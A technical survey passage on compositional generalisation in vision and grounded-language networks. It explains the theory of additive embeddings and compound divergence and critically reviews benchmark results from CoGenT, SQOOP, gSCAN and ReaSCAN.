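A network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and computes its answers from that list. If the embedding of a red square is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square, the chain argument applies to each number in the list.

Uselis and colleagues (2025) looked for this structure in image-recognition networks that they trained from scratch to name two attributes of an object, such as a digit and its colour. Each attribute had *n* possible values, and each value appeared in training with *k* values of the other attribute. When *n* was 3 and *k* was 2, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar pairs, but their accuracy at naming digits was about 78 percentage points lower on new pairs.

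Up to four times as many images of the same pairs helped little, and accuracy on new pairs was still 60 to 80 points lower. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because each value had only one partner. If red things are always squares and squares are always red, no number of images can show which property is the colour. However, Uselis and colleagues found the same thing in a set of photographs where each value had two partners and chains of seen pairs linked all the values.

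Training on a larger share of the possible pairs did help:

- With less than about 10 per cent of pairs, the networks could not reliably identify even single attributes.
- With roughly 10 to 75 per cent, the embeddings contained the information but were not yet close to additive.
- Above 75 per cent, they were nearly additive, and accuracy on new pairs passed 90 per cent on most datasets.

These accuracies are somewhat inflated because Uselis and colleagues used the same held-out pairs to select the best version of each network. Additivity and accuracy both rose as the training pairs became more varied, but this does not prove that one caused the other.

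The same work proves that if embeddings are exactly additive and their component vectors are sufficiently independent, two partners per value are enough to classify every missing pair. The proof uses a particular pattern of pairs that forms a ring. Two partners per value would not be enough in every pattern, as this made-up example with four colours and four shapes illustrates:

| Colour | Shapes seen in a ring | Shapes seen in two blocks |
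|---|---|---|
| Red | square, circle | square, circle |
| Green | circle, triangle | square, circle |
| Blue | triangle, cross | triangle, cross |
| Yellow | cross, square | triangle, cross |

In both patterns, each colour is seen with two shapes and each shape with two colours. In the ring, a chain of seen pairs connects every colour to every shape, so the seen pairs determine all eight missing ones. No such chain connects red or green to a triangle or a cross in the blocks, and the seen pairs there determine none of the missing ones.

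Two partners per value suffice in the theorem, but the networks needed 75 per cent of pairs. The theorem assumes an embedding that is already additive, while a network trained from scratch has to become additive first. ShapeWorld trains on 89 per cent of its pairs, which is above the networks' 75 per cent, and CoGenT trains on 67 per cent, which is below it, but the 75 per cent figure may not carry over to other tasks.

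Additive embeddings are enough for generalisation under these assumptions. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that they are also necessary if a system meets three requirements. The system computes its answers with a *readout*, a simple classifier applied to the embedding.

- *Divisibility*: the readout can express every combination of values.
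- *Transferability*: a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations is right about all the others.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities.

They prove that embeddings must then be additive, and that changing one attribute must move the embedding at right angles to the movement caused by changing any other. A permitted training set can consist of just one starting combination and, for each attribute, one more that changes only that attribute. With two colours and two shapes, this means seeing three of the four pairs, just as an additive learner needs three prices to calculate the fourth.

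The title is broader than the proof, which covers attributes with two values each and linear readouts trained in a standard way. Uselis and colleagues also describe stability as an idealisation. A system with a more flexible readout might generalise without additive embeddings. They found partly additive embeddings in three families of pretrained models, and more additive embeddings went with better performance on unseen combinations.

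### Measuring how new the combinations are

Designers also need a way to compare splits. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, call the basic parts *atoms* and their combinations *compounds*. A good split, they argue, has similar frequencies of atoms in training and test but very different frequencies of compounds. They compare frequencies with the Chernoff coefficient:

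C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the frequency of item *k* in training and qₖ is its frequency in the test. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no items in common. The two measures are:

atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅

compound divergence = 1 − C₀.₁

Because compounds have a lower exponent, the coefficient depends more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often. Suppose a compound makes up 10 per cent of the test data but 0.1 per cent of the training data. It adds 0.063 to the coefficient with an exponent of 0.1, but only 0.010 with an exponent of 0.5.

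CoGenT does well by this standard. The atoms here are colours and shapes, and the compounds are colour-shape pairs. If the three shapes are equally common, and so are the colours allowed for each shape, every colour makes up 1/8 of the objects in both conditions and the atom divergence is 0. Only the eight colours of sphere appear as compounds in both conditions, and each makes up 1/24 of the objects. The coefficient is therefore 8/24, and the compound divergence is 1 − 8/24 = 2/3.

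A test containing only ShapeWorld's three test pairs would have a higher atom divergence. Four of the seven colours would never appear in it, and the divergence for colours would be about 0.35, above the limit of 0.02 that Keysers and colleagues set. A drop in accuracy on such a test could partly reflect the different mix of colours.

Keysers and colleagues applied the measures to questions paired with database queries. Their most demanding splits had a compound divergence of about 0.7. A split whose test query patterns never appeared in training had a compound divergence of only 0.008, evidently because the new patterns were made largely of smaller pieces that had appeared in training. The three architectures they tested, which are now old, were less accurate on splits with higher compound divergence.

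Later researchers adapted the method to less controlled data. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) requires only that every atom occur at least once in training, so some atoms may be rare. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses the measures to split a dataset labelled with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes.

Compound divergence measures how unfamiliar the test combinations are, but it doesn't measure whether the training pairs determine them. If the test uses each of the eight missing pairs equally often, the ring and the two blocks in the table above both have an atom divergence of 0 and a compound divergence of 1. But an additive learner could calculate every missing pair in the ring and none in the blocks, so a designer should check the links as well as the divergence.

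With three or more attributes, the demands of a held-out test also depend on how many attributes a test item shares with its nearest training example. Suppose small blue cubes are held out, but small cubes in other colours occur in training. A network could treat "small cube" as a single unit, combine it with "blue" and pass without separating size from shape. Camposampiero and colleagues call the minimum number of shared attributes the *compositional similarity index*. They trained more than 5,000 models and found that accuracy generally rose with the index, even when the amount and variety of training data stayed the same.

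### One vector for a whole scene

The additive form works well for a single object, but it creates ambiguity when a scene contains several. If a network represents a scene as the sum of everything in it, a red square and a blue circle give red + square + blue + circle, which is also the sum for a blue square and a red circle. The structure that lets a learner calculate a missing pair therefore loses the binding between colours and shapes. The 2026 theorem by Uselis and colleagues does not address this problem, because it treats an image as a list of attributes without specifying which object has which.

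Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, develop this into an argument about CLIP, a widely used model trained on images with captions. CLIP is a *dual encoder*, meaning that it computes one embedding for the whole image and another for the whole caption. It scores how well they match by *cosine similarity*, which depends only on the angle between the two. The argument about binding has three steps:

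1. An image of a car and a ball should be close to the embeddings of "car" and "ball" and far from those of other objects. The best position for it is in the direction of the sum of the two.
2. A red car should remain close to other cars, so its colour can shift the embedding only slightly, towards "red".
3. The sum for a red car and a black ball is then the same as for a black car and a red ball, provided that neither colour is more typical of one object than of the other.

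They make similar arguments about spatial relations and negation. For negation, their conditions require the vector for "not a car" to point in exactly the opposite direction to the vector for "car". "Not a car" and "not a ball" are then only as similar to each other as "car" and "ball" are, even though both negated phrases are true of almost everything.

According to the abstract, no such space can correctly represent any two of basic content, binding, spatial relations and negation. The proofs address only the three pairs that include basic content. Even for these pairs, the first step imposes a stricter condition than basic content requires. An image of a car and a ball only has to be closer to "car" than to a word like "tree", and many positions near the sum satisfy that. A space could therefore preserve the binding by putting the two arrangements at slightly different positions. The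 argument gives a good reason to expect dual encoders to bind poorly, but it does not prove that all of them must.

Some evidence suggests that CLIP's embeddings retain information about which attributes belong to which objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the loss of binding to the comparison between image and text. An adapted version of CLIP trained to bind attributes to objects did only about as well as the original on spatial relations.

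Kang and colleagues propose comparing every patch of the image with every word of the caption, instead of compressing each scene into one vector. A small network then scores the resulting map. On a binding test made from CLEVR scenes, this raised accuracy from 20 to 40 per cent, where guessing would give 25.

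## Training experiments: models that learn from artificial images and captions

The theory identifies missing pairs that a learner could work out from its training data, but it relies on assumptions that real networks may not satisfy. Training networks from scratch on generated data is the clearest way to find out what they do. If a network fails on a new combination, the experimenter can change the architecture or the data, train it again and see what makes a difference.

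### ShapeWorld's first results

Kuhnle and Copestake trained ten networks of the kinds that researchers then used to answer questions about photographs. Most had one part that processed the image, another that processed the caption, and a way to combine their outputs. One of the simpler designs multiplied the two outputs, which were lists of numbers, entry by entry. The most elaborate design, which had parallel and alternating versions, used *co-attention* to match regions of the image with words, phrases and the whole caption.

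Each network trained entirely from scratch on 640,000 captioned drawings, in 5,000 batches of 128, and had stopped improving by the halfway point at the latest. Since the generator never repeats an example, accuracy on the training data measures how well a network handles new drawings of familiar combinations.

This table gives accuracy in per cent on training, validation and test data, in that order. Guessing would score 50.

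| Dataset | Multiplication | Parallel co-attention | Alternating co-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shape | 81 / 70 / 66 | 90 / 77 / 78 | 92 / 81 / 77 |
| Several shapes | 72 / 71 / 72 | 72 / 71 / 69 | 71 / 68 / 68 |
| Spatial relations | 57 / 52 / 54 | 63 / 65 / 64 | 54 / 52 / 55 |
| Quantities | 56 / 56 / 58 | 76 / 77 / 78 | 74 / 77 / 78 |

With one shape per image, the alternating network scored 92 per cent in training and 77 per cent on the test pairs, so it partly generalised. Most of the loss came from true captions. When a true caption named both a colour and a shape, accuracy fell from 97 to 66 per cent. When a false caption named the wrong colour, accuracy fell only from 100 to 89 per cent, and when it named the wrong shape, accuracy rose from 73 to 78 per cent. The network was thus much more likely than in training to output "false" for a correct caption, such as "There is a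 yellow rectangle" for an image of a yellow rectangle.

The same shift is easy to miss in the dataset with several shapes, because the multiplication network scored 72 per cent overall in both training and testing. Its accuracy on true captions fell from 76 to 54 per cent, while its accuracy on false captions built from attributes in the scene rose from 78 to 95. The network had become more likely to reject captions, and the two changes cancelled out, so the equal overall scores do not show perfect generalisation. A text-only baseline scored only a few points lower on this dataset, so the overall score is also weak evidence about how the network handles images.

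No network scored above 63 per cent on spatial captions, even in training. The parallel network accepted over 80 per cent of true captions that named specific colours and shapes, but it rejected only 30 to 39 per cent of captions that reversed the direction. The multiplication network rejected nearly all the reversed captions but accepted fewer than half of the specific true ones. Each network favoured one answer, and neither could reliably tell left from right. Because a network can't recombine relations it hasn't learned, their held-out scores can't be used to assess compositional generalisation.

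The scores on quantities are also less impressive than they look. Kuhnle and Copestake generated a separate test for each quantity word, and on test data the parallel network scored 60 per cent with "most", 51 with "all" and at most 62 with any word. These scores cannot average to the 78 per cent it scored on the full dataset, so that dataset must have contained something helpful that was missing from the separate tests. Kuhnle and Copestake suspected that the networks used rough estimates of number or majority instead of the words' exact meanings.

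### CoGenT and a shortcut that works in one direction

Later networks did far better on questions about artificial scenes. Many were *neural module networks*, which assemble a different network for each question from small, reusable networks called modules. To answer "What colour is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?", such a network might combine modules that find large things, metal things and spheres, followed by modules that shift to the right, find cubes and identify a colour.

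*Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network whose modules pass on a *mask*, a map of the image with high values at the selected objects. An experimenter can view each mask to check the intermediate steps, such as whether the module for "metal" has selected the metal objects. The network scored 99.1 per cent on CLEVR.

It did much worse on CoGenT, where the cubes and cylinders swap colours between Condition A and Condition B. After training in Condition A, a version of the network scored 98.8 per cent there and 75.4 per cent in Condition B. Mascharka and colleagues then measured how often it identified an object's shape and colour correctly:

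| Training | Shape, A pairs | Shape, B pairs | Colour, A pairs | Colour, B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A only | 90% | 22% | 91% | 84% |
| With some data from B added | 77% | 81% | 90% | 86% |

Accuracy on new pairs of colour and shape fell sharply for shape recognition but only slightly for colour recognition. The masks show the same pattern. In one scene, the module for "cube" selected a grey cube and a blue one but missed a cyan cube, and it partly selected a brown cylinder. The module for "brown" correctly selected that cylinder, although it had never trained on a brown cylinder.

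The colour rule, which treats colour as a sign of shape, would score one third in Condition B if the shapes are equally common, but the network scored 22 per cent. Spheres alone would have contributed 30 points if they had made up a third of the objects and the network had still recognised 90 per cent of them. So the 22 per cent probably covers only cubes and cylinders, on which the rule would score zero. If so, the network mostly followed the colour rule but had also learned something about shape.

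The split may explain why the shortcut ran in only one direction. In Condition A, a brown object that is not a sphere must be a cube, so its colour determines its shape. But a cube may be grey, blue, brown or yellow, so shape never determines colour. Colour may also be easier for a network to learn, and CoGenT can't separate the two explanations. A dataset that reversed the split, so that shape determined colour but colour did not determine shape, could separate them. If colour were still easy for networks and shape still hard, the split would not be the whole explanation.

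A network can thus score 75 per cent while failing almost completely at one part of the task, presumably because many CLEVR questions don't depend on the shape of a cube or cylinder. Comparing networks by their overall CoGenT scores means comparing them partly on questions that the swap doesn't affect.

Mascharka and colleagues also continued training with 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from Condition B. Accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent in Condition B and stayed at 96.9 in Condition A. After the same kind of training, an earlier module network reached 92.7 per cent in Condition B but dropped to 76.1 in Condition A. *Transparency by Design* claims an improvement of more than 20 points over earlier CoGenT results based on this difference in Condition A scores. Before the extra training, the two networks were less than two points apart in Condition B, at 75.4 and 73.7 per cent. The results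 show that a modest number of examples can stop a model relying on the shortcut without much forgetting, but the new pairs are then no longer held out.

### SQOOP and the number of partners

CoGenT has a single split, so it can't show how a network's accuracy depends on the number of missing combinations. SQOOP lets researchers measure this by varying how many different characters may follow each first character in the training questions. Its 36 letters and digits and four spatial relations make 5,040 possible questions. If only one character may follow each first character, training questions with A first might always have B second. If 35 may follow, training includes every pair.

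Bahdanau and colleagues used one million training examples regardless of the number of partners. One partner gives only 144 different questions, each with about 6,900 images, while 18 partners give 2,592 questions with about 390 images each. A larger training set therefore can't explain any rise in accuracy on new pairs as the number of partners increases.

Bahdanau and colleagues tested two general-purpose networks that could learn the task. In FiLM, the question determines how much the network scales and shifts each visual feature. MAC works in steps and can focus on different words of the question at each step. Both got fewer than 1 per cent of questions wrong when training covered every pair. With one partner, FiLM got 34.7 per cent of questions about new pairs wrong and MAC 13.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy rose with more partners, and MAC's error fell to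 9.2 per cent with two and 0.5 per cent with 18.

MAC's average for one partner combines very different outcomes. In three of 15 training runs, its error was about 0.5 per cent. If the average covers those 15 runs, the other 12 had an error of roughly 17 per cent. All the runs used the same architecture, so chance during training determined whether a network generalised. In the successful runs, one step attended mainly to the first character and another to the second. An experimenter who trained MAC only once could have reported either that it generalises or that it doesn't.

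### Why the wiring matters

A module network with the right wiring solved even the one-partner version almost perfectly. It had three modules, which Bahdanau and colleagues connected as a tree or as a chain. For the question "Is there an A left of a B?", the two arrangements work as follows:

- **Tree:** One module processes the image with the word "A", another processes the image with the word "B", and a third combines their outputs with the word "left".
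- **Chain:** The module for "A" processes the image and passes its output to the module for "B", which passes its own output to the module for "left".

The tree made almost no errors on new pairs, while the chain did barely better than guessing. The chain also failed with 18 partners, though it learned the task easily when training covered every pair. When five copies of the chain were trained with one partner, their answers to new questions hardly agreed.

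A plausible reason is that the module for "B" in a chain receives its input from another character's module. If B had only one partner in training, its module may have trained only on output from the module for "A", so a question about C and B gives it unfamiliar input. In a tree, the module for "B" always works directly on the image. If the first two modules output only their characters' positions, the third can compare those positions regardless of which characters they belong to.

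The one-partner version is harder than it may seem, because one partner for each first character gives only 36 training pairs. As in the price example, an additive learner needs a chain of seen pairs, and connecting 36 first characters to 36 second characters takes at least 71. With only 36, a learner that treated "A" in first place and "A" in second place as unrelated parts could not calculate all the missing pairs. If the program picks each partner at random, about a third of the characters also never come second in any training question. The tree can handle this because it uses the same module for a character in either place. A general-purpose network has to learn that the two uses are equivalent, so some of its errors may come from an unfamiliar position rather than an unfamiliar pair.

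Bahdanau and colleagues had fixed the tree's wiring and assigned a word to each module. They next tried having the network learn these choices during training. In some experiments, the network could adjust the probability that it used the tree instead of the chain. In others, it had the tree but had to learn which words each module should use. This table gives errors on new pairs with one partner, using modules that share most of their weights. The ± values are standard deviations between runs.

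| Network | Error on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Tree, everything supplied | close to 0% |
| Learned wiring, starting at 90% tree | 0.4 ± 0.1% |
| Learned wiring, starting at 50% tree | 0.8 ± 0.5% |
| Learned wiring, starting at 10% tree | 47.5 ± 1.0% |
| Tree, learned choice of words | 27.2 ± 16.0% |
| MAC | 13.7 ± 10.0% |
| FiLM | 34.7 ± 4.6% |

A network that started with a 10 per cent chance of choosing the tree layout never learned to use it. That chance is high compared with harder tasks, where the number of possible layouts grows exponentially. Learning which words to use was easier with slightly more varied training data. With two partners, nine of ten runs were almost perfect and the tenth had an error of 26 per cent, whereas MAC succeeded in only one of ten runs.

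A chain fits one-partner training data as well as a tree does, so training does little to push the network towards the tree, which is the structure that generalises. The network tends to keep whatever structure it started with. Bahdanau and colleagues conclude that replacing hand-built parts with learnable ones may not be enough, and that training may need explicit pressure towards systematic solutions.

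### How finely to divide a network

The tree's success also depends on what the images contain. In the original SQOOP, each image has five characters, so even when a network is trained only on questions about A and B, the images still show A beside many other characters. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) uses a harder version, in which each training image contains only the two characters in the question, and each character appears with only one other.

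With five characters per image, a tree with a single shared module, adjusted by the word it received, was correct on about 99.8 per cent of new pairs. With two characters per image, which made the images less helpful, a tree with a separate module for each word did better than the shared one, so the choice of modules mattered even with the correct wiring. D'Amario and colleagues cite a second study by Bahdanau and others, which found that the design inside each module also affects systematic generalisation.

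They studied this further using handwritten digits that varied in identity, colour, size and lighting, making 450 combinations. Every training set had 210,000 examples, but the number of combinations differed. When training covered few combinations, accuracy on new ones could be very low. An in-distribution test would not have shown this, because accuracy on familiar combinations was close to 100 per cent throughout.

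Networks with an intermediate division, one module for all colours and another for all digits, generalised better than those with a single module for everything or a separate module for each value. The division helped most in the first part of the network, which processes the raw image. This may be because a module that handles every colour can learn what colours have in common, while a separate module for digits makes colour less likely to influence the answer. However, D'Amario and colleagues gave every network the correct layout for each question, as in the SQOOP experiments.

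### A network that divides the image itself

*Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* introduces SyncNet, a network that does not need a layout for each question. SyncNet divides the image among six modules, which exchange messages through a shared channel. Each module has a *phase*, which is a direction in an abstract space. A message has its full effect if the sender's and receiver's phases point the same way, no effect if they are at right angles, and a negative effect if they are opposite. The phases change over eight steps, and another module with no access to the image produces the answer from the messages it receives.

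On SQOOP, SyncNet's accuracy on new pairs was 72.9 per cent with one partner, 81.1 per cent with two and 96.3 per cent with four. The next best network was between four and six percentage points behind each time. With eight or more partners, the leading networks were about equally accurate. The comparison included FiLM and a Transformer, the general-purpose architecture behind most current language models.

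This is the best result in that comparison but not the best on SQOOP. The comparison left out the 2018 tree, which solved the one-partner version, and MAC, which averaged about 86 per cent on it, well above SyncNet. Omitting the tree was reasonable, since it succeeds only when someone supplies its layout and tells its modules which words to use. The two projects also trained their networks differently, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the newer figures provide no evidence that general-purpose networks have improved on the hardest version since 2018.

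The experiments suggest that SyncNet benefits more from a stable division of work among its modules than from synchronised communication between them. Versions that matched modules by their content instead of a lasting phase scored 70.2 and 72.5 per cent with one partner, which is within the variation between runs. Giving all six modules the same weights reduced the score to 67.0 per cent, though this also made the network smaller. In a trained SyncNet, swapping the image regions that the modules held reduced accuracy to chance.

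The same experiments show that an in-distribution test can reveal little about a design choice. Removing a learned preference that steers SyncNet's modules towards different parts of the image lowered accuracy by one point on Sort-of-CLEVR, which holds out no combinations, but left every run at 50 per cent on SQOOP with one partner. Training appears to have stalled in those SQOOP runs, so they are better evidence of a failure to learn than of a failure to recombine.

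### Five thousand networks without captions

A network trained with captions or questions may fail on a red square because it can't recognise that a red object is square, or because it can't connect the words to the image. Camposampiero and colleagues isolated the visual part by training networks to name an image's attributes without captions. They did more than 5,000 training runs across six datasets, including CLEVR, and most of the main image architectures.

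Nearly every network was perfect on familiar combinations of attribute values, and none could handle values missing from training. Accuracy on new combinations of familiar values usually fell in between. Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not change the overall pattern, so too little training does not explain it.

The most successful networks had a separate sub-network for each attribute. An error about shape then changes only the weights used for shape. This design requires several times as many weights, so Camposampiero and colleagues also designed a smaller network that separates only the first layer and shares the rest. This table compares both with ResNet-18, an ordinary image-recognition network, on combinations absent from training. An answer counts as correct only if every attribute is right.

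| Dataset | Ordinary network | Separate first layer | Separate sub-networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 25% | 54% | 54% |
| I-RAVEN (abstract puzzles) | 11% | 66% | 76% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 42% | 54% | 71% |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 34% | 44% | 47% |

The gain agrees with the handwritten-digit experiments, in which a separate image encoder for each kind of attribute helped most. Two groups found similar benefits with different tasks and architectures, so the benefit is less likely to be specific to either benchmark. But the improved networks still failed on almost half of the new CLEVR combinations, even though they had a separate label for every attribute in training. These networks had no words to connect to the image, so language can't be the only obstacle to handling a new combination such as a red square.

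### Variety, structure and scale

SQOOP and the handwritten digits provide good evidence that variety in training improves generalisation, because both experiments changed the variety while keeping the number of examples fixed. They don't show how much variety is enough in general. SyncNet got 96 per cent of new pairs right after training on four of 35 partners, or about 11 per cent of pairs. Uselis and colleagues' image-recognition networks needed more than 75 per cent. ShapeWorld's training data contained 89 per cent of its colour-shape pairs, and its best network still lost 15 points.

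The difference is partly due to what the designers held out. SQOOP withholds pairs of characters from the questions, but its images still show characters in many combinations, and each character in a question is a separate word. Naming the colour and shape of one object is harder for a network, because both attributes affect the same patch of the image. The share of pairs seen in training is therefore meaningful only in the context of the task.

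The evidence about architecture is also strong within its limits. The tree and the chain had the same kinds of module and the same training data, so the wiring must explain the difference in their results. But the successful designs all incorporate knowledge about the task, such as that a SQOOP question has two characters and a relation, or that the objects in a dataset vary in shape and colour. No one can list all such facts for a system that accepts any question about any image.

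For that reason, many researchers hope that broad training will supply the structure that these designers built in by hand. The experiments give only a little evidence on this. Camposampiero and colleagues found that networks already trained to classify photographs generally did worse on new combinations than networks trained from scratch. However, they tested only three pretrained networks, all older image-recognition designs. Their result suggests that earlier training can introduce unhelpful biases, but it is weak evidence about models trained on vast numbers of captioned images.

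A large pretrained model was probably trained on common objects with many partners and rare ones with few, so the experiments on variety suggest it would have more trouble with rare objects. But it was also trained on many other tasks in which word order and combination matter, and it may have learned a general method that works even for an object with one partner. A SQOOP network starts with no knowledge and trains on a single task, so it can't have learned such a method elsewhere. Its failure with one partner shows that the data and architecture were not enough by themselves, but it doesn't show how a model with broader training would perform.

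## Training experiments: agents that follow instructions in generated worlds

An agent that carries out a command has to output a whole sequence of actions, such as "turn left, walk, walk, push", so it is far less likely to be right by guessing than a network that answers "true" or "false", which is right half the time. In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) tried random sequences of the correct length, and only about one in a thousand was right.

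The program can still compute the correct answer. It searches the scene record for the object that the command describes, plans a route there and adds any actions the verb and adverb require. Networks train by imitating these computed sequences, and an answer normally counts as correct only if every action matches. When an answer is wrong, an experimenter can check whether the agent went to the wrong object or reached the right one and then did the wrong thing.

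### One command from words to actions

The best-known suite of this kind is gSCAN, which adds a world to the purely verbal commands of SCAN. According to *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, the agent usually stands in a six-by-six grid, among circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. A command consists of a verb ("walk to", "push" or "pull"), a description of an object and sometimes an adverb. The network receives a list of numbers for each cell, with separate entries for colour, shape and size, rather than a picture.

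The network has to learn these rules from examples:

- "Small" and "big" are relative to the other objects that fit the description.
- An object of size 1 or 2 is light. An object of size 3 or 4 is heavy, and moving it by one cell takes two pushes or pulls.
- The agent pushes an object until it meets a wall or another object.
- "Hesitantly" adds a pause after each step, "cautiously" adds a look to both sides before each step, and "while spinning" adds a full turn before each step.

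Take a made-up scene in which the agent is in row 2, column 1, facing east. A blue square of size 3 is in row 4, column 3, and another of size 4 is in row 6, column 6. For the command "Push the small blue square", the program works like this:

1. Both objects are blue squares, so "small" picks out the one of size 3.
2. It is two columns to the east, and the route goes sideways first: walk, walk.
3. It is two rows to the south: turn right, walk, walk.
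4. Two free cells lie between the square and the wall, and the square is heavy: push, push, push, push.

For "Walk to the small blue square hesitantly", the answer would be walk, stay, walk, stay, turn right, walk, stay, walk, stay. If the second square had size 2 instead of 4, both commands would refer to that square.

### Which combinations the agents could handle

The pushing example belongs to one of gSCAN's held-out tests because the training data contain no commands to push a square of size 3. They do contain commands to pull squares of that size and to push circles and cylinders of that size. Moving any of these objects takes two actions per cell.

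The suite came with a baseline that combined a recurrent network for the command with a convolutional network for the grid. A year later, Qiu and colleagues trained a Transformer with *cross-modal attention*, which uses the grid cells to process each word and the words to process each cell. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) modified that network in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* and called their version GroCoT. The table gives the percentage of sequences each network got exactly right, rounded to whole numbers.

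| What training leaves out | 2020 baseline | Transformer (2021) | GroCoT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Red squares as targets | 24 | 99 | 100 |
| Yellow squares named by colour and shape | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Circles of size 2 described as "small" | 35 | 99 | 100 |
| Pushing squares of size 3 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Targets to the south-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cautiously", except for one example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
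| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| Sequences of more than 15 actions | 2 | not reported | not reported |

Some of the baseline's middling scores are about what guessing would produce. When the command was "the square" and the square was red, picking an object at random would succeed half the time, and the baseline succeeded 53 per cent of the time. For "the red square" it scored 8 per cent, below the 17 per cent for a random choice. With small circles it was right about half the time if the command also gave the colour, evidently because it chose at random between two circles of that colour. Its score on yellow squares had a standard deviation of 39 points across training runs.

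Ruis and colleagues generated extra training examples for the baseline by swapping phrases that occurred in similar contexts. This raised the score on red squares to 79 per cent but did not improve it on yellow squares, and it lowered the score on the random split to 88 per cent. The extra examples included red squares as targets, but the commands still never described a yellow square as "yellow". As with the swapped examples for CoGenT, the method works only when the swapped parts are interchangeable.

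### Finding the object and producing the actions

The tests that both the Transformers and the baseline failed all require the agent to produce an unfamiliar pattern of actions, whereas in the tests the Transformers passed, it mostly has to find the right object.

In the south-west test, an agent facing east must turn left twice, walk, turn left again and walk to reach a cell one step west and one step south. It has practised walking west and walking south, but never this pattern of turns. The baseline agent ended in the correct row or column 63 per cent of the time and typically walked all the way in one direction without making the last turn.

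Qiu and colleagues found that their agent ended at the target in 98 per cent of the "cautiously" commands and 88 per cent of the "pull while spinning" commands, even though most or all of its action sequences were wrong. But the agent moves when it pulls an object, so its final position is an imperfect sign of whether it found the target. Sikarwar and colleagues ran a better test by adding the number of the target's cell to every command. Scores on the "cautiously" and "pull while spinning" commands and on south-west targets hardly changed, so finding the object was not the main obstacle.

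The failure on "pull while spinning" is much better evidence about compositional generalisation than the failure on "cautiously". Training included more than 66,000 commands with "while spinning" and more than 68,000 with "pull", and only the pairing was new. With only one example of "cautiously", the network may not have learned the word, much as SCAN's networks had too little information about "jump". Even 50 examples raised the baseline only to 5 per cent, which shows how poorly it learns from few examples, but learning a word is a different ability from recombining known ones.

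### Why attention solved so much so soon

Within a year, a Transformer that was not designed for these tests nearly solved four that had looked hard for neural networks, or had at least given unreliable results. Cross-modal attention was important to this improvement. Without it, the Transformer's score on red squares fell from 99 to 32 per cent, while its score on the random split fell only from 100 to 97. An in-distribution test would have shown little of the importance of cross-modal attention.

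Cross-modal attention did not improve results for every kind of combination, though. Qiu and colleagues added commands such as "a blue square north of a red circle" and left all targets north of their reference object out of training. On these, the Transformer scored 59 per cent with cross-modal attention and 86 per cent without it. They suspected that the version with cross-modal attention had fitted the training data too closely. GroCoT later scored over 99 per cent on the same test.

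Sikarwar and colleagues also worked out how attention can solve the simplest version of the task. They trained a network with a single attention layer to find the object named in a command such as "red cylinder" in a grid. Each word in the command adds to the score of every cell that matches it, and the network picks the cell with the highest score. A red cylinder scores on both words, while a red circle or a blue cylinder scores on only one. Adding the scores also works for pairs of words that never occurred together in training. The network was right about all the held-out pairs, though the researchers had first changed the training data for one of the two tests.

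The theory relies on this additive scoring, and gSCAN makes it easy by supplying colour and shape as separate numbers. Networks that start from images have to separate the two attributes first, and the ones Camposampiero and colleagues tested often failed to. The scores near 100 on gSCAN are therefore good evidence that attention can recombine attributes it is given, but weak evidence that it can do so when it has to perceive them.

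The Transformer also needed a lot of data for such a small language. Its scores on most tests dropped sharply when it was trained on less than about 40 per cent of the 360,000 examples, whereas someone who understood how adjectives work would not need 100,000 examples to apply them to three shapes. When Qiu and colleagues removed one shape, one colour and one adverb from the suite, the network needed more than 80 per cent of the smaller training set.

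### What harder commands exposed

Another possible explanation is that gSCAN's tests were too easy. Wu and colleagues pointed out that scrambling the words of a gSCAN command never makes it ambiguous. For example, "square the to red walk" can only mean "walk to the red square". They also found that the agent needs both colour and shape to identify the target in only about 63 per cent of the test examples for yellow squares and for red squares. In many of the others, there is only one yellow thing or only one square.

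The second flaw makes a middling score hard to interpret, but it can't explain the Transformer's 99 per cent. A network that used only colour or only shape would often go to the wrong object in the 63 per cent of cases where both matter.

ReaSCAN has longer commands, such as "walk to the red square that is in the same row as the blue cylinder and in the same column as a green circle". Its program adds *distractors*, objects that an agent would choose if it ignored or mixed up part of the command. On commands with two location clauses, like this one, a network like the gSCAN baseline scored 90 per cent when the program chose the other objects at random and 53 per cent when it chose distractors. Both figures come from random splits, which held out no combinations.

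The next table gives scores on ReaSCAN's held-out tests. The graph network, which represents objects as connected points, was among the best models on gSCAN before the Transformer.

| What training leaves out | Graph network | Transformer | GroCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yellow square" in commands | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| Red squares as targets | 42 | 59 | 93 |
| "Small cylinder" in commands | 88 | 93 | 99 |
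| Two particular objects in one command | 70 | 80 | 94 |
| "Same size as" and "inside of" in one command | 53 | 59 | 86 |
| A third clause joined by "and" | 57 | 76 | 76 |
| A clause inside another clause | 22 | 26 | 27 |

The Transformer scored 99 per cent on red squares in gSCAN but 59 per cent here, so its earlier success depended partly on the simpler commands and scenes. GroCoT recovered most of the loss, mainly by processing the command and the grid separately before combining them. Its scores may be slightly too high, because Sikarwar and colleagues used a few examples from each held-out test to select the best version of the network.

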